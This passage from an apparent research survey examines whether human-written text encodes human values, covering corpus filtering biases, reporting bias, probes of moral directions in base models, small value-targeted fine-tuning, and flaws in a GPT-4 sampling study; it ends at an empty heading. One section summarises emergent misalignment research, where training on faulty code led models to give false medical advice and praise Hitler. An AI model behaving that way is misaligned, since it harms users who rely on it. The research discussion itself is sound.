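A word with a frequency of one in a million has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a batch of a million words. Its expected frequency doesn't fall, but if each batch entirely replaces the last, a word that drops out never returns. An uncommon moral conviction could disappear in the same way, even if no model is biased against it. Riis also shows that publication rules rewarding quality, correctness or novelty can preserve richer structure.

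The problem is less severe on the real web than in the case of complete replacement, because people keep writing and the old collections still exist. A developer who wants only human-written text can use pages collected before 2022, but those pages get older every year and don't show how people's values have changed since.

### Dates and genres

Corpora that draw on libraries and archives are quite different from web text. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) contains about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Its documents date from before the eighteenth century to the 2020s and fall into six collections: government, culture, science, web, code and structured facts.

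The government collection has more than 407 billion tokens, about a fifth of the total, and consists of financial, legal and administrative documents. It should be rich in explicit rules and poor in accounts of how anyone felt about following them. The culture collection holds books and periodicals whose copyright has expired, all from institutions in the United States or the European Union. Much of its literature therefore dates from the nineteenth century or earlier, and a model trained on it would meet more Victorian novelists than living ones. (Some researchers use dated text of this kind deliberately, to build models of past periods.)

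This material overlaps very little with ordinary web corpora. Langlais and colleagues examined the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, a widely used English web corpus, and found that less than 2 per cent of the pages were also in Common Corpus. They also point out that web corpora contain little creative writing. This matters for the claim that text contains human values, because fiction describes private motives and conduct that people rarely report about themselves.

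Web corpora are also losing some good sources. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that website terms restrict the use of 45 per cent of C4, an older web corpus built by Google. Site owners had blocked crawlers from a further 5 per cent, and the best-maintained sites were overrepresented in that part.

### What filters remove

Developers discard much of the text they collect. To build one common kind of quality filter, they choose documents that count as good, such as Wikipedia articles, and train a small program to recognise similar text. The program scores every page, and developers drop those below a threshold. The choice of examples therefore affects whose writing stays in the dataset.

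*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews two findings about such filters. Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Lucy and colleagues found in 2024 that quality filters often systematically exclude particular communities and topics. An audit, *Data Caricatures* (2025), concludes that African American Language is often both underrepresented and misrepresented in open training corpora.

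The losses can be large. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that filters based on resemblance removed 11.2 to 44.6 per cent of the content, while a list of banned sexual words removed 1 to 4.2 per cent of the mentions of named people, places and organisations. The quality filters left most of the toxic content in place. Developers also treat languages differently. For the multilingual model described in *Apertus* (2025), they kept only the highest-rated 10 or 33 per cent of documents in each of 20 major non-English languages, but sampled the other languages at random.

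Filters meant to remove harmful text may affect some groups more than others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four such filters on sentences from about 100,000 English documents in Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a filter based on a list of sexual words flagged 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3 per cent of those mentioning Central Americans, a rate so high that one or two words on the list may account for it. A filter that estimates toxicity from the wording flagged only 8.1 per cent of the same sentences mentioning Central Americans.

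Two students then judged 500 sentences, and would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. This probably overstates the general error rate, since the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Even so, word lists seem to delete a good deal of harmless writing about the people whose values a corpus already records least well.

A filter that removed every hateful page and nothing else would still make the corpus a worse description of what people value, because the remaining text would make its authors look kinder than they are. The developer may well want that kindness in an assistant.

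### How much text expresses values

Researchers who count value statements often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, whose refined version lists 19 broad goals, including societal security, caring for others and humility. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) describes a dataset of 74,231 sentences in which annotators marked every expression of these values. For example, "We need to do more to protect the environment" expresses concern for nature.

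About 51 per cent of the sentences express at least one value. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that only about 6 per cent express more than one. Societal security appears in 8 or 9 per cent of sentences, while humility and tolerance each appear in fewer than 3 per cent.

The 51 per cent comes from a set of documents that are 89 per cent news articles and 11 per cent political manifestos, all on current policy questions, so it is not an estimate for the web. Journalists and politicians often appeal to values when they write about policy, far more than a web page such as a hair salon's price list would. Even a low rate would leave plenty of material. At 25 tokens to a sentence, a corpus of 30 trillion tokens has 1.2 trillion sentences, and if only one in a hundred expressed a value, there would be 12 billion such sentences.

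Deciding whether a sentence expresses a value is partly a matter of judgement. Yeste and Rosso cite Falk and Lapesa (2025), who found systematic uncertainty in value annotations by both people and models. The performance of programs trained for the task is indirect evidence of its difficulty. A program trained to detect whether a sentence expresses any value scored about 0.73 on F1, a measure that combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Flagging every sentence would score 0.67. The best average score for identifying which of the 19 values were present was 0.33.

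These programs were fairly small, so their failures don't show that the information is missing. Some of it lies outside the sentence, since giving trained classifiers the whole document raised their average scores by 0.025 to 0.038. Annotators also mark values that a sentence presents as frustrated or under threat, so a sentence marked as expressing a value may not endorse it.

### Norms that nobody writes down

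Counting value statements misses the values that nobody bothers to state. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme showed in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. "Murdered" was more common than "breathed" in the very large collection of text they examined, because writers assume readers know that people breathe but consider a murder worth reporting. Gordon and Van Durme called this gap between the world and the written record "reporting bias".

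Moral norms are subject to the same bias. Hardly anyone writes that a rescuer should avoid blowing up the building, although Yudkowsky's burning-building parable depends on that kind of unstated preference. If the most widely shared norms are also the least written about, a corpus might omit the most important part of human values.

The usual reply is that people write a great deal when someone breaks such a norm. If newspapers prefer stories about kept wallets, as they do in the candid society, this reporting bias misleads readers about how often finders keep them. But it also makes it easy to learn that people disapprove of theft, because the stories describe the finder as shameless and the owner as distressed.

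Excuses work in a similar way. A man who explains at length why he missed his mother's funeral shows that he expects readers to think he should have gone. Even a phrase like "poor but honest" reveals what the writer assumes about poverty.

Stories report what is surprising, whether or not it is wrong. Newspapers cover lottery winners, for example, and people who give a kidney to a stranger. But the language around a surprising event usually makes clear whether the writer admires it or is appalled, so this objection seems fairly easy to answer.

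Silence about ordinary conduct is harder to interpret. People rarely remark on what everyone does and approves of, but they also rarely remark on common practices that they would condemn if they thought about them. Novelists in a society with domestic servants might mention servants often and never ask whether they get enough sleep. Shared wrongs can therefore go unremarked in text just as shared decency does, which is a particular problem for anyone trying to infer idealised values from it.

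Shocking stories are also better at showing that people object to something than how strongly they object. A reader of crime reports learns that killing is terrible, but not how much risk of death people accept in exchange for faster roads. Arguments about speed limits and the cost of medicines supply some of that information, but only for trade-offs people have had reason to discuss.

If nobody has ever been in a position to break a norm, there are no stories about breaking it. Readers can often extend a known norm to a new case. Someone who has read about many kinds of injury doesn't need a report of a mother thrown from a building by a gas explosion to recognize it as a harm. The reply to reporting bias is therefore strong for familiar harms and close variations on them, but much weaker for choices that no person has ever faced, such as how a very powerful machine should reshape a society.

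### Film characters as survey respondents

If stories reveal norms by dramatising their violation, they may also exaggerate how far people disagree. Chi, Jamalova and colleagues tried to measure this in film in *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (2026). They took 734 lead characters, 250 female and 484 male, from the scripts of 160 US films released between 1990 and 2019. For each character, they gathered dialogue and scene descriptions, averaging 180 lines and 133 actions. A language model prompted to act as a psychologist, a linguist and a sociologist condensed these into 15 observations about the character.

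Chi and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer as each character. The model received the observations and the character's name, age and period. It then responded to three statements from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of values and attitudes. The researchers compared its answers with those of real Americans over the same three decades.

Female characters rejected all three statements more firmly than male characters did, and the gaps between the sexes were wider than among real respondents. The characters' answers also varied more from decade to decade, without a consistent trend. On the five-point scale, where a lower score means a more egalitarian answer, the average differences from real respondents were:

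- "Men make better political leaders than women do": 0.77 points lower.
- "A university education is more important for a boy than for a girl": 1.21 points lower.
- "When jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women": 1.57 points higher.

Chi and colleagues suggest that the gaps are wide because heroes embody ideals and villains hold views the film treats as wrong, so a single film can contribute both egalitarian and traditional attitudes. That explains the wide gaps better than the averages. Characters were more egalitarian than the public about leadership and education but much less egalitarian about jobs, so neither a progressive nor a traditional slant in Hollywood would account for all three results. If the pattern is real, no single rule for discounting what films imply about gender would work even for these three closely related questions.

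Some of the pattern may be an artefact. The variation between decades partly reflects which films and characters happened to be in the sample, and the significance tests treat characters from the same film as independent. The main weakness is that GPT-5-mini's own assumptions about men and women can affect its answers. The prompts never told it to answer as a man or a woman, but they did include names, and the model can infer a good deal from the name Susan and the year 1994 without any evidence from the script. Asking the same questions with only the name, age and period would show how much the scripts contribute, but Chi and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

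## What can be read out of trained models with little extra data

Auditing a corpus shows only what a model could learn about values, while testing a trained model shows what it did learn and how much extra data a developer needs to make that knowledge usable. Suppose a researcher shows a base model sixteen moral judgements with yes-or-no labels, and its answers then match people's on hundreds of new cases. Each label carries at most one bit, so sixteen labels can't contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. Most of the information must already have been in the model, and a base model can only have learned it from the pretraining corpus.

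Experiments that read human values out of trained models with little extra data are the strongest evidence that human text contains those values. Some examine a model's internal activity, and others give the model a little extra training and observe how its behaviour changes.

### How a probe works

When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to these numbers to find out what they encode. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes a typical design. The researchers run a sentence through a model with 16 layers and average the numbers over the whole sentence, which gives 2,048 numbers, h₁ to h₂₀₄₈, for each layer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds a constant:

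score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈ + b.

A positive score means "moral" and a negative one "neutral". Training adjusts the probe's weights until the scores fit a set of labelled sentences. The weights define a direction in the model's internal space, and a sentence's score depends on how far it lies along that direction. The researchers fit a separate probe at each layer for each of six "moral foundations", the concerns into which one psychological theory divides morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

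Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier could learn a good deal of morality from its own labels, so its success would reveal little about the model. A weighted sum can't interpret a sentence, so it succeeds only if the network already represents the relevant distinction in a form the sum can use. Even so, a probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers can learn a lot from thousands of labels, so results that need very few labels are more convincing.

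A probe cannot show that the model uses what the probe finds. A network might encode whether a sentence concerns harm but give the same answers without that information. To test for use, researchers have to alter the network's internal activity and see whether the output changes. Unused information still counts towards what the text contains, because the model must have learned it from the text, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do.

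### One direction for pleasantness

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) used almost no information from labels. Their test was the utilitarianism section of ETHICS, a public benchmark of moral judgements. Each item asks which of two short scenarios is more pleasant. In one pair, somebody eats an apple that looked tasty and sweet but turned out to be sour. The other scenario is worded the same, except that the person eats a laundry detergent pod. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

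The model was OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which is based on GPT-3 and turns any passage into 1,536 numbers. The researchers entered each scenario without instructions and applied principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. The scenarios' positions along that single direction identified the more pleasant one in 73.9 per cent of test pairs. BERT-large, an older Google model, had scored 74.6 per cent after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) on the whole training set of about 14,000 labelled pairs.

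Some labels are still necessary, because the analysis doesn't show which end of the direction is pleasant. Choosing the wrong end would give a score of about 26 per cent. Freire and colleagues used the training labels to choose the end and to set the classifier's threshold. Choosing the end takes one bit of information, and setting the threshold probably takes only a few more.

The labels supply only a handful of bits, far fewer than the direction does. Before seeing any evidence, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about which scenario in a pair is more pleasant. A predictor that is right 73.9 per cent of the time removes about 0.17 bits of that uncertainty, if it errs equally often whether the first or the second scenario is more pleasant. If the errors are also independent, this comes to about 860 bits over 5,000 test pairs, which the labels could not have supplied.

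The choice of scenarios also helps the method somewhat. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the data vary most, and people wrote these scenarios to vary in pleasantness. With a random set of web pages, the main direction would more likely have been topic or length. Freire and colleagues acknowledge this hidden supervision. They also tried 14 models with five prompts and two methods of comparison, and 73.9 per cent was among the better results. But choosing one of 140 combinations adds only about seven bits of information, so that choice can't account for much of the score.

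BERT-large is a much weaker model, so the comparison with it doesn't show that labels add almost nothing. With 300 components instead of one, the best accuracy rose to 81.84 per cent, and a separate group reached 88 per cent by prompting GPT-4. A single direction therefore leaves out much of the information about pleasantness that can be drawn from models.

An embedding model is not quite a base model either, because developers train it further to give similar numbers to passages with related meanings. That training is about similarity of meaning, not moral ratings, so it seems unlikely to be the source of the result.

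### Moral directions and average ratings

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues had already looked for a single direction. They turned verbs such as "lie" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" and converted these into lists of numbers with a version of BERT adapted to whole sentences. The main direction of variation ran from things one should do to things one shouldn't. They then scored 117 questions along this direction and compared the scores with people's yes-or-no answers. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 online participants from various countries.

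Scores along the direction depend partly on context. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4. Other scores were far from people's answers. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, while the students averaged 0.0 and the online participants 0.8. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1, although nearly everyone approves of it.

When the researchers chose the starting verbs at random, the main direction correlated at best moderately with people's answers. Choosing clearly good, neutral and bad verbs therefore supplied part of the information needed to locate the model's moral knowledge.

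In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues asked a model for moral ratings instead of examining its internal activity. They took 480 scenarios from five published studies, including yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. They used 16 as examples and had GPT-3.5 rate the other 464 from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

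Dillion and colleagues suggest that moral judgements may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few obvious features, such as whether someone acted intentionally, caused damage or hurt a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 predicted people's judgements less accurately when intuitions competed. People rated it as wrong for a coach to root for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it rated killing enemies in war as worse than people did.

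A high correlation also allows large disagreements about how good or bad things are. If people rate three acts −1, 0 and 1, and a model rates them −3, 0 and 3, the correlation is perfect. This seems to happen in practice. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) compares two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. A correlation doesn't test how much worse one act is rated than another, which matters if a machine has to weigh a small harm against a large benefit.

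Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked whether such agreement depends on familiar wording. They took 30 of the same scenarios and changed a few words, or even a single letter, so that the meaning changed a great deal. People and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated both versions. On a scale where negative numbers mean immoral, some of the averages were:

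| Scenario and its new version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator before an elderly neighbour gets in → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Copying a classmate's answers in an exam → a classmate's notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

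In the first three cases, the model's rating hardly changed, as if it were still responding to the familiar sentence. In the last case, it changed more than people's ratings did. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing changes that would expose this weakness, and a reader might take "shave" for a misprint. Larger and newer models may well handle most of these sentences correctly, but the results show that agreement on published scenarios can overstate how well a model would do on slightly different ones.

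These rating studies are also limited as evidence about text because GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had all gone through post-training, so people's feedback could have contributed to their moral judgements. Post-training may also move models away from human opinion. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the survey answers of advanced models cluster tightly outside the range of human groups, and attributes this to current alignment practices.

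### What base models contain

Testing models before post-training separates the two sources. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with their post-trained versions in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They used about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations (all those listed above except liberty). To find a direction for care, for example, they averaged the model's internal activity over the care scenarios and subtracted the average over the comparison scenarios. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as expressing care lay further along this direction than other posts.

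The researchers found some separation for every foundation in every base model, 35 combinations in all. The separation was slight in the weakest cases, where the direction would rank a post that expresses the foundation above one that doesn't only a little more than 55 per cent of the time. They also reported each result at the layer where the separation was largest, which makes the figures look somewhat better. Authority was generally the easiest foundation to detect and loyalty the hardest.

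Post-training had no consistent effect. It strengthened the care direction in one Llama model but weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5-7B. The base models already had these directions, so the moral concepts probably did not come mainly from people's feedback. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rearranges moral structure that pretraining has already created.

Adding one of these directions to a model's internal activity changed its answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the amount added, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This worked in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, across base and post-trained models. The result shows that the directions can influence a model's answers, but not that the model normally relies on them.

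Detecting which moral foundation a sentence involves is different from distinguishing right from wrong. "He comforted the crying child" and "he mocked the crying child" are both about care, so a direction that detected only the topic would not distinguish them. The evidence from Reddit is mostly about detecting topics.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied the verdicts of 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, half of them base models. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only one to three tokens, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Some pairs differ morally, while in others one phrase is unwise, rude, ugly or unjustified by the evidence without being immoral. They measured how much more favourably each model completed a sentence about the better phrase.

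In every model, ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) had a strong effect on moral answers. They were not specific to morality, since they had about the same share of the total effect when the model judged a rude remark or a risky shortcut. Disabling them weakened both kinds of verdict by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, disabling the ten heads removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

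The models nevertheless contain the distinction between moral and other standards. Liga and colleagues showed each model five example sentences, then asked it to complete a new phrase followed by "is a matter of". Among the words for the five standards, each model's most probable choice matched the human annotators' choice in 81 to 92 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The labels in the five examples, each with five possible values, carry at most 5 × log₂ 5, or about 12 bits. The result holds for the base models too, so it is among the best evidence that text supplies moral distinctions and that very little extra data is needed to retrieve them.

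It is also a good example of information that a model contains but hardly uses. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers removed the direction associated with moral words or replaced it with the direction for another standard. This weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight. The models usually distinguished cruelty, as a moral matter, from rudeness, as a matter of manners, but they judged both using largely the same internal processes.

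The same heads also respond to phrases about someone's good or bad luck, where nobody's conduct is in question. A developer who tries to locate "good" inside a model by contrasting good with bad might therefore find a direction that mixes virtue with good manners and good luck, and would need further examples to separate them.

### Eighty examples

Another way to measure how much developers have to add is to fine-tune a base model on a small set of examples. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) did this with GPT-3 models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive categories and wrote down how the model should respond to each, drawing on US and international human rights law. Their training set was 80 questions with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions were on broad topics, such as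 why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten addressed areas where the model had done badly. One of these asked what makes a person beautiful, and the training answer was that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations.

Human raters who didn't know which model had produced each answer then scored new answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended position. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the base models in every category, and lower on an automatic measure of toxicity. Ratings improved most in the largest models. On most tests of general ability, the largest fine-tuned model stayed within one percentage point of its base version.

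Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia that they had not chosen for their values. These models were less toxic than the base models but more toxic than the models trained on the 80 answers. Part of the reduction in toxicity therefore came from the values in the answers, and part came from good prose in general.

The training set contained 80 answers of at most 340 words each, or at most 27,200 words in total. At about six bytes a word and one bit of information per byte, that is roughly 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. Even the lowest informal estimate of the size of human values, 10⁸ bytes, is about 5,000 times larger. The answers could not have taught GPT-3 a morality from scratch, so training on them must mostly have selected among ways of writing that it had already learned. Larger models also improved more, which fits this explanation because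 they had learned more from the same kind of text.

The answers may have selected fairly shallow behaviour. A model could raise its score by adopting a careful tone and saying that views differ, without better understanding why the topic is sensitive. The new behaviour was also uneven. Some slurs and other derogatory terms disappeared from the words the models most often attached to social groups, but other stereotypes took their place, and smaller fine-tuned models associated Muslims with terrorism.

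The result also does not show that the corpus favours the values in the 80 answers. Solaiman and Dennison present their positions as one cultural perspective and suggest that other groups could write their own examples. If 80 different answers would make the same model express a different morality, the corpus contains several moralities and the examples determine which one the model expresses.

### Training on one fault

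In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A comment under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post about how complex human values are, summarises this line of research as finding that models that learn to write bad code may also start giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler, and that one or a few directions in their internal activity often control all of this behaviour.

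Examples of bad code contain no information about Hitler. If the model had stored each kind of misconduct separately, training it on one should not have affected the others. The spread of misconduct from one kind to others suggests that the model already had something like an axis from good to bad and that the training moved it along that axis. The commenter adds that training a model to be good in many respects might likewise make it good in others.

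Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model imitate the kind of person who deliberately supplies faulty code. Text contains a lot of information about what kind of person does what, and such a person is probably more likely than average to be malicious elsewhere. The model would then be using descriptive knowledge of which faults go together, and wouldn't need to classify them as bad.

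In either case the link between the faults came from earlier training, but not necessarily from pretraining. Betley and colleagues' best-known experiments used GPT-4o, a post-trained model. Post-training rewards good conduct and discourages bad conduct across many topics, so it could create or strengthen such an axis. Emergent misalignment is therefore weaker evidence about human text than the experiments on base models are.

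### Why a short pointer doesn't make values simple

It is tempting to conclude that if one direction can control so much, human values must be simple. The post on which the comment appears argues that people's values can be learned only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a few narrow channels. It relies on a result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about a learner that watches an expert and tries to do nearly as well. If the expert's goals depend on k features, it is enough to watch m demonstrations, where

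m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and γ determines how far ahead the expert plans. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a horizon of about 100 steps (γ = 0.99), the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and about 120 million for ten. This doesn't support the post's conclusion that complex values would be hopeless to learn, because the formula gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, and fewer might also be enough.

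Another commenter raised a more basic objection, that a direction for goodness, like one for "elephant", means nothing without what the rest of the model has learned. Abbeel and Ng's formula has a similar limitation, because it assumes that the learner already knows the k features and only needs to find out how much each one matters to the expert. It doesn't include the data needed to learn what counts as cruelty or a broken promise.

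This objection leaves the case for human text intact. It only blocks the further step from a short pointer to simple values.

A trained model's size sets a rough upper limit on the complexity of whatever approximation of goodness it contains. The first commenter accepted the objection and pointed out that a model with eight billion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies eight gigabytes. The approximation must fit in that space along with everything else stored in the model. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the limit would be about 3.6 gigabytes. This limit applies only to the approximation, which may lack whatever is hardest to compress.

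### What the test questions leave out

Nearly all these results come from questions on which people agree. For the utilitarianism section of ETHICS, one group of workers wrote and ranked scenarios from the perspective of a typical person in the United States. Other workers reranked them, and the benchmark excludes sets of scenarios with substantial disagreement. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of five annotators judged the intended version better. These rules make sense for a test that needs correct answers, but they remove the cases in which people's values conflict.

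The texts used to test models can be heavily selected. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, asked 20 post-trained models which of Schwartz's ten basic values a short Russian text expresses. Without definitions or examples, the models gave the reference answer 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. But two other language models had supplied the reference answers, and the researchers used only the texts on which those two agreed, about a third of those both had labelled (14,516 of 43,165). From these they chose 1,000 on which the agreed label scored highest. Even on the final texts, two independent human annotators chose the same value only 62.4 per cent of the time.

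The models also tended to label texts about universalism (concern for all people and for nature) as benevolence (concern for those close to us). They made this mistake in 29.5 per cent of the texts about universalism, and the opposite mistake in only 2.9 per cent of the texts about benevolence. A developer who used these labels to work out what people care about would underestimate their concern for strangers.

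Test questions may also appear in the pretraining corpus. ETHICS has been public since 2020, and Dillion and colleagues took their scenarios from published papers, so a model's training data could include both the questions and people's answers. Dillion and colleagues checked for this by examining how GPT completed a given opening, according to *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*. This can detect a model that reproduces a scenario word for word, but it could miss one trained on a paraphrase or a discussion of the results.

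Memorisation probably doesn't explain some of the other findings. Schramowski and colleagues used BERT's moral direction to pick the more acceptable of two statements in 84.16 per cent of 966 ETHICS pairs, and BERT dates from 2018, before ETHICS existed. In the pleasantness experiment, thousands of memorised answers would be unlikely to line up along a single direction. Liga and colleagues addressed the problem most directly, by writing new phrases for their main experiment.

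New phrases can still describe familiar situations. Many stories, for example, already show that it is better to comfort a crying child than to mock one. Questions that divide people, or that nobody has yet had reason to ask, are harder. They have no agreed answers against which to score a probe or a fine-tuned model, so high accuracy on existing benchmarks does not show how much the text reveals about them.

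## Whether models separate what is common from what is right

A model can match people's moral judgements on hundreds of cases and still confuse what people usually do with what they think they should do. Training on next-word prediction doesn't tell the model which claims are descriptive and which are normative, and often the wording of the text doesn't make this clear.

The word "normally", for example, can report a habit or recommend one. "People normally wait until everyone has been served" might come from a study of restaurants or from an etiquette guide. If most diners start early, the researcher is wrong but the etiquette writer is not. Because the wording is the same in both cases, the training signal for the sentence itself is also the same.

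The study and the guide usually continue differently. The study might give a percentage, and the guide might warn that starting early looks greedy. A model predicts these continuations better if it can identify the kind of document, so training indirectly rewards it for learning the distinction. But plenty of text never makes clear which sense the writer intended, sometimes because the writer had not decided.

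### How people use "normal"

People themselves mix what is common with what is right when they judge what is normal. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), asked people about the average, ideal and normal amounts of various things, such as television watched in a day. The amounts people called normal tended to fall between the average and the ideal. A writer who means only to report what is normal may therefore shift the figure towards what they approve of, so the text that models learn from mixes the two as well.

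Something similar happens when people name the first number that comes to mind. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the results of a 2020 study by Bear and others. On average, participants estimated that people watch 3.38 hours of television a day and gave 1.63 hours as the ideal, but the first number they thought of was 2.87, between the two. For sleep, the ideal was higher than the estimated average (7.84 hours compared with 6.69), and the first number was again in between, at 7.32.

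The 2020 study also used an invented activity called flubbing, so that participants had no prior opinion of it. About 1,200 people each saw 100 amounts of flubbing with a health grade beside each amount. When the grades favoured long sessions, the first number that came to mind was higher than the participants' own estimate of the average, and when the grades favoured short sessions it was lower. When the best grade went to a middling 50 minutes, there was no detectable difference. The formula that best fitted the answers was

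P(x) ∝ frequency(x) × e^value(x),

where P(x) is the chance that the amount x comes to mind.

Suppose four hours of television is twice as common as two, but people rate two hours one unit better. Frequency alone would make four hours twice as likely to come to mind, but the difference in value multiplies the odds of two hours by e, or about 2.7, so two hours comes to mind more often despite being less common. Anyone who used these spontaneous answers to estimate what people do would wrongly conclude that two hours is more common.

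### GPT-4's averages, ideals and samples

Sivaprasad and colleagues put the same kind of question to GPT-4. In separate conversations, they asked for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and the number with neither word attached. They call the third answer a sample. If the samples reflected only what the model had learned about frequency, they should fall above and below the average about equally often.

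The first version of the paper covered 36 everyday quantities, and the sample fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of them. The probability of getting at least 24 by chance is 0.033, or about 0.065 if equally lopsided results in the other direction also count, so this was modest evidence even taken at face value.

The researchers illustrate the effect with television, at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. GPT-4 gave an average of 3.5 hours, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 2.5. The paper measures the shift as

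α = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal),

which is positive when the sample has moved towards the ideal. Here α is 1 hour. The average and the ideal are 1.5 hours apart, so the sample has moved two-thirds of the way.

An appendix to the same paper gives a different sample for this question, 3.5 hours at temperature zero, which is no shift. At the usual higher temperature, the three figures were 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25, a shift of about 7 per cent of the distance.

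### Samples near three

The full results for the 36 quantities raise a more serious doubt. Some of GPT-4's samples are absurd, while people's first answers to similar questions are sensible:

| Quantity | GPT-4's average | GPT-4's ideal | GPT-4's sample | People's first number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.70 | 1,859 |
| Minutes on social media in a day | 144.1 | 30 | 3.05 | 59.1 |
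| Times swearing in a day | 80 | 0 | 2.97 | 11.26 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.40 | 7.70 | 3.20 | 7.32 |
| Computer crashes in a week | 0.55 | 0 | 3.80 | 1.14 |

Two-thirds of the 36 samples lie between 2.5 and 4, whatever the unit. Samples cluster more tightly at temperature zero, where the sample is exactly 3 for 30 of the 40 quantities listed in the appendix and from 2 to 4 for the rest.

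A habit of giving small numbers would look like a pull towards the ideal, because GPT-4's ideal is below its average for 30 of the 36 quantities. A program that always answered "3" would be on the same side of the average as the ideal for 26 of the 36, compared with 24 for GPT-4's sample. GPT-4's sample is on the same side of the average as 3 for 34 of the 36. The ideal is above the average for only six quantities, and the sample is above the average for two of these, cups of coffee and loads of laundry, whose averages of about two are also below 3. These data therefore provide almost no evidence that GPT-4's samples move towards ideals.

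Post-training is one possible cause of the habit. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that models trained to follow instructions can describe a distribution correctly but still fail to sample from it, and traces the failure to post-training. This would be consistent with a model reporting an average of 2,400 calories and then offering 3.7.

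The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. In the appendix, the prompt for the average refers to the hours of television "a person watches", while the prompts for the ideal and the sample both refer to hours "for a person to watch". The second phrasing sounds a little like advice, so if GPT-4 did lean towards the ideal on some questions, it may have been answering the question as written.

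Sivaprasad and colleagues also compared the size of each shift in GPT-4 with the corresponding shift in people and found a correlation of −0.02, which they interpret as evidence that the model's values differ from ours. Samples that cluster near 3 for reasons unrelated to values would produce the same result.

### The larger version of the test

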